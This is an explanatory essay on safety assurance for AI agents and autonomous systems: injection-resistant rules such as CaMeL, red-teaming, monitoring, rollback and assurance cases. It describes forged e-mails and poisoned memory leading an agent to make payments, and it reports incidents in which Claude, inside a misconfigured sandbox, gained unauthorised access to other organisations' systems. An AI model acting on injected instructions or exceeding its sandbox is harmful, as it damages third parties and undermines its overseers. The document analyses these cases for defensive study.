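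The rule also covers less than it seems to. Suppose the user writes, "When Anna says the boiler is fixed, pay her $80 at the account in my address book." A forged e-mail can trigger the payment before the boiler is fixed, and the rule permits it because neither the recipient nor the amount came from the e-mail.

The rule also depends on correct labels. If the mail program automatically saves details from incoming messages in the address book, an attacker's account number can end up in a source that the interpreter treats as trusted. The rule's logic is still correct, but one of its assumptions has failed, as in the wet road example.

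### What the rules cost in lost tasks

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, through CaMeL and their own extension of CaMeL. The runs included no attacks on the agent. The planning model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic.

| Type of task | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Blocked by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace chat | 21 | 6 | 6 |
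| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Office work | 40 | 28 | 5 |
| All | 97 | 49 | 17 |

Both systems blocked 17 harmless tasks, or 18%, and the share was twice as high in banking. Both let the plan run in another 22 cases, but it didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planning model to do better in such cases. They didn't test the model without protection, so the results don't show how many tasks it would have completed.

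Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it has no natural way to express a rule such as "every incident ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed or passed on". CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states, and a standard tool called a model checker follows every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path and the planning model rewrites the plan. Agents are easier to assure than taxis in this respect, because a computer can check a plan written as a program before it runs.

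In a simulated security centre, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the gap was expected. CaMeLoT could fully check 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies in advance. The other six depend on facts known only while the plan is running, such as who can currently open a shared file.

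### Red-teaming as a search over text

When testing an agent, the adversary controls what the agent reads, such as e-mails, web pages and the results of tool calls, just as it controlled traffic and weather in the search for the taxi's worst case. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In automated red-teaming, one model attacks another.

The attacking model writes a message and places it in a simulated inbox. The agent then does its task using fake tools, and a scoring program reads the log. The score should reflect near misses, as the robustness value does in falsification, so the program might give an attack partial credit if the agent opens the payment tool without using it. The attacking model then revises its message and tries again.

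Anthropic's tool Petri searches over whole environments as well as single messages. An auditor model sets up a scenario and runs it over many turns, other models score the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

Measures of coverage mean little for these agents. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words, and a real e-mail is much longer. Estimating a failure rate is also harder than for a taxi. Importance sampling requires the natural probability of each event, and an attack has none because the attacker chooses the words. Attackers can also keep trying. If 1% of injected messages succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success.

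Defences that pass a fixed set of tests have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. Rules enforced outside the model make weaknesses easier to find, because testers no longer have to try every possible wording of an attack. For the payment rule, they can look for tools that mislabel data, or for ways to move money without the payment tool.

### A sandbox that was connected to the internet

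A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can act without affecting anything outside. "The agent has no internet access" is a simple invariant for a sandbox, and it doesn't depend on what the model does. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which this invariant failed.

An outside partner had built the tests to measure how well Claude models could break into computers. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In each of the four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

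Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In August, while preparing material for outside evaluators, the company came across a set of transcripts that this search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

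Checking that the search finds the four known incidents again is a useful test, similar to planting faults, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A more direct safeguard is to have a separate program try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run, and cancel the run if the program connects.

### Memory, drift and rollback

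An agent that keeps notes between sessions can behave differently after its developers have approved it, even if nobody updates the model. Suppose an e-mail on Monday says that the company no longer checks invoices under $500, and the agent saves this as a note. On Thursday, in a new session, it reads the note and pays a false invoice for $450. If the memory stores the text without the label that marks it as tainted, the text will be treated as trusted data in later sessions.

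Runtime assurance for agents therefore has to cover memory as well as actions. Developers can check new information before it enters long-term memory, and save regular checkpoints so they can restore an earlier version. If they discover the false note on Friday and go back to Sunday's checkpoint, they remove the note but also lose the week's useful notes, and they don't recover the $450.

They also need a drift detector that runs independently of the agent, because an agent with a corrupted memory may misreport its own behavior. The detector can count blocked calls or payments to new recipients in the tool logs and add up small changes with a cumulative-sum test. As with other monitors for rare events, most of its alarms are likely to be false.

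### Approval by people, and actions that cannot be undone

Many agents ask a person to approve each important action. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, its user spends over an hour on approvals. People soon start to approve requests without reading them. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have described this approval fatigue to the US government as a core weakness. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to supervise the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

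Asking people only about actions that are hard or impossible to reverse makes better use of their attention. If ten of the 200 requests are payments, permanent deletions or messages to new recipients, checking those ten takes about three minutes.

Developers can also make more actions reversible. A mail program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a file system can move deleted files to a bin. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that they can be reversed as a unit. Holding a message helps only if the monitor raises an alarm before the message is sent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes, and assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

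Stopping is usually a safe fallback for software. But if an agent has moved 400 of 1,000 customer records to a new database, stopping it leaves both databases incomplete, so the fallback has to finish the move or undo it.

### Halting a model during training

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a problem similar to Anthropic's in September 2026, when one of its research models gained limited internet access. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November it described its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment, which is a form of proof testing.

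OpenAI's system automatically stops a job if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In those 35 seconds, an agent that makes two tool calls a second could make 70 more. If somebody takes five minutes to notice the problem and give the order, it could make 670. A fast halt therefore limits the damage from a long series of small actions, but a single irreversible action still needs to be blocked beforehand.

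OpenAI also wants any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning to have a written safety argument before it continues. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, calls full safety cases of the kind used in other industries "an aspirational north star". It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

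### Can the principles work without a full specification?

The main argument against applying the three principles to language models is that nobody can completely specify what the principles require for a general-purpose agent. An invariant needs a definition of harm, a worst-case search needs a range of conditions, and a monitor needs a description of normal behaviour. Dai and colleagues cite Cummings, who thinks generative AI is too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems at all. They themselves argue that giving control to such a model increases the risk of catastrophe if developers can't model, bound and monitor its rare failures.

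However, a rule can be useful without a full specification. The payment rule prevents one kind of theft without defining what it means to handle e-mail well, and it would still work if the owner replaced the model with a better or worse one. Like a drone's geofence, it needs no machine learning. For an agent with a few powerful tools, a handful of such rules can prevent many of the worst outcomes, though they also block some tasks.

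Narrow rules protect much less against harm that an agent causes through permitted actions. An agent can summarise a contract misleadingly, or write code with a subtle flaw, without breaking any rule about tools or data. Developers then have to rely on testing and monitoring the model itself, and the evidence that these methods work is weaker.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examined Anthropic's evidence that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently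 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, but removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change. METR had much more access to non-public data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

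A rule that prevents an agent from paying an account found in an e-mail does not weaken as models become more capable, unlike a safety argument that relies on a model's limited ability.

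## Can the three principles be combined into one argument that a system is safe?

The three principles produce different kinds of evidence: proofs about invariants, results from a worst-case search, and records of alarms and drills. An assurance case combines this evidence into one structured argument. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reports that certification increasingly requires such a case in aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence.

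### A small case for a delivery robot

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for autonomous systems' assurance cases. In an assurance case, a claim is a statement about the system, evidence is a fact that supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies it. A claim without a justification is an assumption.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels on the footpaths of a university campus at up to 1.5 m/s. "The robot is safe" is too vague to support with evidence, so its engineers claim that it is acceptably safe on those footpaths, in daylight and without ice. They then divide this into smaller claims, here with invented numbers:

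| Principle | Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The robot can always stop within the space that its laser scanner shows to be clear | A proof about the safety filter; brake tests | The brakes deliver at least 1.5 m/s²; the scanner detects every person |
| Worst-case search | After repairs, the robot hits someone in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 random simulated encounters without a collision | Simulated people and scanners behave like real ones |
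| Monitoring | If the brakes or scanner degrade, the robot stops within two seconds at least 99% of the time | 300 planted faults, all handled in time | Planted faults resemble real ones; stopping is safe anywhere on the route |

None of these claims is enough alone. If the robot meets 500 people a day, the second claim would still allow a collision every two days.

The engineers also have to argue that the three claims together are enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues call this a side claim. It depends on the hazard analysis, because a robot that satisfies all three claims could still block a wheelchair ramp.

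Listing the assumptions shows where the claims depend on each other. Suppose the scanner misses people in black coats. The safety filter lets the robot drive on, the simulator contains no such people, and the monitor reports a healthy scanner. The false assumption that the scanner detects everyone has then undermined all three claims.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues recommend recording reasons for doubt, or "defeaters", in the case itself. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a video of the robot hitting a cyclist. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, for example that all the brake tests took place on dry paving. The engineers could address that doubt by testing the brakes on wet leaves. If the brakes slow the robot at only 1 m/s² there, its stopping distance grows from 0.75 to 1.125 metres, and the engineers have to change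 the safety filter.

### Do layers multiply?

Suppose the robot's planner fails in one dangerous encounter in 10,000, and so does its guard. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in 100 million, but only if the failures are independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, give the general formula:

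P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the two layers' overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each layer fails on a particular kind of demand. The covariance is positive when both layers tend to fail on the same kinds of demand.

For example, 1% of encounters might happen in low sun, where each layer fails once in 100, while neither ever fails in other light. Each layer still fails once in 10,000 encounters overall. But both fail together in one encounter in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), 100 times the rate you get by multiplying their overall failure rates, even though the layers don't affect each other.

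Testing can't establish the lower figure in practice. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that joint failures occur no more than once per 100 million demands takes 300 million demands without a joint failure. The second layer was meant to avoid a test of that size. Littlewood and Povyakalo think estimating the covariance is about as hard.

Layers do help, though. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) notes that Airbus flight controls use differently designed software channels and have flown for very many hours with apparently no critical failure. Experiments also show large benefits on average, but an assessor can't tell from an average how much a particular pair of layers helps.

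Some situations are hard for any driving system. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set included such a scene, so two perception systems from different developers could both fail on it.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a stronger argument for one kind of pair. The argument came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The station had two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

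The argument goes as follows:

1. The pair fails only if both the primary and the guard fail.
2. A perfect guard never fails, so the pair can fail only if the guard is imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect guard fails whenever the primary does.
4. The chance of joint failure is then at most the chance that the primary fails and the guard is imperfect.
5. A design fault is either present in the guard or not, whatever the current demand. If the two probabilities are known, learning that the guard is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether the primary will fail this time, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

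If the primary fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the guard is imperfect, the bound is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

or one joint failure in 100,000 demands. Low sun doesn't spoil this calculation, because it can make a guard fail but can't make a perfect guard imperfect.

The argument assumes that the layers share very little. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel-control computer in charge was sending the pumps correct commands, but a fault kept them from arriving. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed, so the alarm depended on the state of the system it was meant to check.

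A monitor also has to be "perfect" with respect to the right property. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled several times, and its pilots' instruments went blank for a while during the recovery. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving that its software met the specification would not have helped.

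Finally, nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance, C, for faults common to both layers, such as a misunderstood requirement. They suggest 0.00001, in line with the limit British nuclear guidance puts on such claims. Adding C doubles the total to about 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Cutting the chance that the guard is imperfect from 1% to 0.1% would then reduce the total only to 0.000011.

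Littlewood and Povyakalo show how much an assessor's doubts can matter. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the primary fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% sure that the guard's chance of being imperfect is below 1%. The assessor can then be at least 90% sure that the joint failure rate is below one in 10 million. However, the failure rate averaged over everything the assessor thinks possible could still be as high as 5%, because both doubts might be justified at once, and these beliefs don't rule out a pair that always fails.

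If the assessor is certain that the primary fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and that the guard's chance of being imperfect is no more than 10%, the highest possible average falls from 5% to about five in a million. Evidence that rules out the very bad cases can therefore be more useful than a slightly better estimate of the likely ones.

The argument rarely helps when the guard uses machine learning. If testers have seen a pedestrian detector miss someone, they know it is imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is the primary's failure rate. A detector that is right 99.99% of the time may prevent many accidents, but the bound is the same as it would be with no detector. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, extend the argument to "quasi-perfect" guards, which are so unlikely to fail in their lifetime that they are as good as perfect, but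 few learned detectors could meet that standard.

The delivery robot could have a bumper switch that cuts power to the motor. The switch is simple enough to be possibly perfect. It acts only on contact, so it can support a claim that the robot won't keep pushing against someone, but not a claim that the robot will never touch them.

### Where the confidence in the guard comes from

Assessors need evidence from proofs, inspection and tests to support the estimate that the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect. They can combine this evidence using conservative Bayesian inference, which also shows how much design evidence can reduce road testing.

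In a simple case discussed by Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the assessor states only a probability p that the software has no faults. If it does have faults, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability x. After k demands without a failure, the chance that it handles the next m is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − x)^k].

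The assessor uses the value of x that makes this smallest. If p is 95%, the chance of handling another k demands is at least 98.7%, and the chance of handling another 10k demands is at least 96.4%. If p is 10%, the chance of handling another k demands is only guaranteed to be at least 48%. The same clean test record therefore justifies much more confidence in a simple guard with a proof than in a neural network that nobody understands.

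One observed failure rules out the fault-free case, and the guaranteed figure drops to zero. To get a useful figure after that, the assessor needs evidence about how bad the faults could be.

A cautious assessor needs more evidence even when no failures occur. Salako and Muhammad considered an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. They then kept only the probabilities that this belief assigns to a failure rate below one in a million, above one in 10,000, or in between. With the least favourable beliefs consistent with those three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 demands without a failure.

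The calculation also assumes that test results are independent. Testing a robot on the same path on 1,000 sunny mornings provides less evidence than testing it in 1,000 different situations. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which even small correlations significantly affected the conclusions.

An initial belief that a whole driverless car is perfect isn't realistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that such cars have already had safety failures, so the goal is a car that is "safe enough". *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing the learned software with conventionally verified safety subsystems, which justify a stronger initial belief that the car is safe.

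### The nuclear sequence

Nuclear power stations usually have protection systems that act in sequence. A control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant starts to leave its normal range, a limitation system brings it back while it keeps operating. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor.

Suppose the control system lets the plant drift ten times a year, and the limitation system corrects nine of these events. The shutdown system then has to act once a year. If it fails once in 100,000 demands, the expected failure rate is one in 100,000 years. A cautious assessor can ignore the limitation system and assume ten demands a year, which gives one failure in 10,000 years. This figure doesn't depend on the limitation and shutdown systems failing independently.

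The limitation system is still worth having because an emergency shutdown is expensive and disruptive. Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal to put a second AI system in front of a car's simple guard follows the same sequence. The analogy is imperfect because a reactor is safe when shut down, whereas a car that brakes hard on a freeway may create a new danger.

### Should the case trust the learned components?

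Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the dependability approach, which minimizes trust in learned components and puts simpler guards around them, from the trustworthiness approach, which relies on evidence about the learned components themselves.

Engineers make their strongest claims about the simpler parts of a system. The main argument for this is that nobody understands a neural network well enough to support a strong claim about it. Proofs about the simpler parts can still hold when developers retrain the network.

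The main argument for the second is that many hazards have no simple guard. A bumper switch can't recognise a blind pedestrian's cane, and emergency braking doesn't help a taxi decide who has the right of way. A guard that reacts only to crude signals also acts late and abruptly. If a network has to handle such a hazard, the safety case needs evidence about that network.

This evidence can come from real and simulated trials and from how the developers collected data and trained the network. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues provide a template for a learned sensor built on such evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as good practice but see two weaknesses. Training sets are so large that another AI system often labels the examples, and its errors can pass to the network being trained. Much of the research also tries to prove that small changes to an image won't change the network's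 answer, but the unchanged answer can still be wrong.

Which approach is better depends largely on how low the failure rate has to be. If one failure in 1,000 demands is acceptable, about 3,000 representative trials without a failure can support the claim directly, regardless of how the network works internally. Trials can't support a target of one in a billion, so a guard that may be perfect is more credible there. A driverless taxi has hazards of both kinds, so its safety case needs both approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion, although they favour guards wherever possible.

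### Keeping the case true after release

An assurance case written for a summer launch may be wrong by November. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, therefore uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements related specifically to safety rather than to qualities such as ride comfort. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the number of collisions as an example of a lagging indicator, because it records harm after it happens. Its example of a leading indicator is the number of pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect, which can rise before anyone is hurt.

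An indicator is most useful when engineers tie it to a claim. The delivery robot's first claim assumes that its brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 1.5 m/s². The operator could measure the deceleration every week and reduce the speed limit if it fell below 1.7 m/s². The claim would still be true at a speed of 1.5 m/s at that point, so the operator would have time to act.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists questions that this approach leaves open. One is whether a set of indicators covers the whole case. The robot's weekly brake test, for instance, does not test for problems with black coats. Another is whether the response to a bad reading is enough to prevent losses.

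After a software update or a move to a new location, assessors must decide how much of the old evidence still counts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry over some confidence if engineers can argue that a change was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which difficult scenarios make up 14% of the old setting and 9% of the new one. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence reaches 84.4% after 200 clean scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence to about 89.9%, and further old evidence adds little.

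Updating the case by hand is slow. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found engineers mostly check by hand how a change affects the case, sometimes without any record of which evidence supports which claim. They want the case for a robot to be a "living" document. Their software links each part of the case to design models and test results, so a change in one can trigger a new check of the other. They demonstrated the approach on an underwater vehicle.

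In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that covers design, operation and later changes. Their example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. A safety controller lets it patrol at full speed when radiation is low, slows it above one threshold and stops it above a higher one.

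Each claim in the case can have a monitor, a minimum confidence such as 95%, and an estimate of the cost of renewing its evidence. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, or confidence falls below the minimum, the software reopens the claim. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use the cost estimates and the danger involved to decide which evidence to renew first.

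So far, the researchers have built only the design part. One tool verified that a 209-state model of the safety controller could never get stuck. Another calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. Whenever an engineer saves a change to the properties this second tool checks, a program reruns the analysis and rewrites the corresponding part of the case. Engineers still have to link the first tool's results to the case by hand, and the monitors for operation are future work.

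Automatic updates also don't check whether a formula expresses its claim. One claim in the example is that a radiation warning always makes the robot enter its cautious mode. The published formula instead requires that the robot is certain to be in cautious mode during a warning at some point. A robot that ignored the first warning and entered cautious mode at the second could satisfy the formula. The program would copy this mismatch into every new version of the case, so a person still has to compare the formulas with the written claims.

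### What regulators ask for

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have jointly published principles for AI, which Abeywickrama and colleagues used as a guide. The regulators want the amount of assurance to match the system's autonomy and the harm it could do. They also call for separation between the AI and other parts of the design, oversight throughout the system's life, and a safety case that is updated as the system changes.

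In aviation, no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Rushby describe guidance under which a system can reach level A, the highest assurance level, with a main channel developed only to level C, if its monitor meets level A. The reasoning is the same as in their argument about possibly perfect guards.

A newer approach has been proposed as the basis for future certification of civil aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to show that the specification captures what people need, that the software meets the specification, and that anything extra in the software does no unacceptable harm. Conventional autopilot code fits this scheme well, but a network that learns to recognise runways from examples does not, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a runway looks like.

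UL 4600 and the British specification PAS 1881 both call for a structured safety case for road vehicles. Regulators can also require a particular safeguard, as NHTSA did in 2024 when it finalised a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a judgement about a whole safety case, but this one covers only the hazards that emergency braking can prevent.
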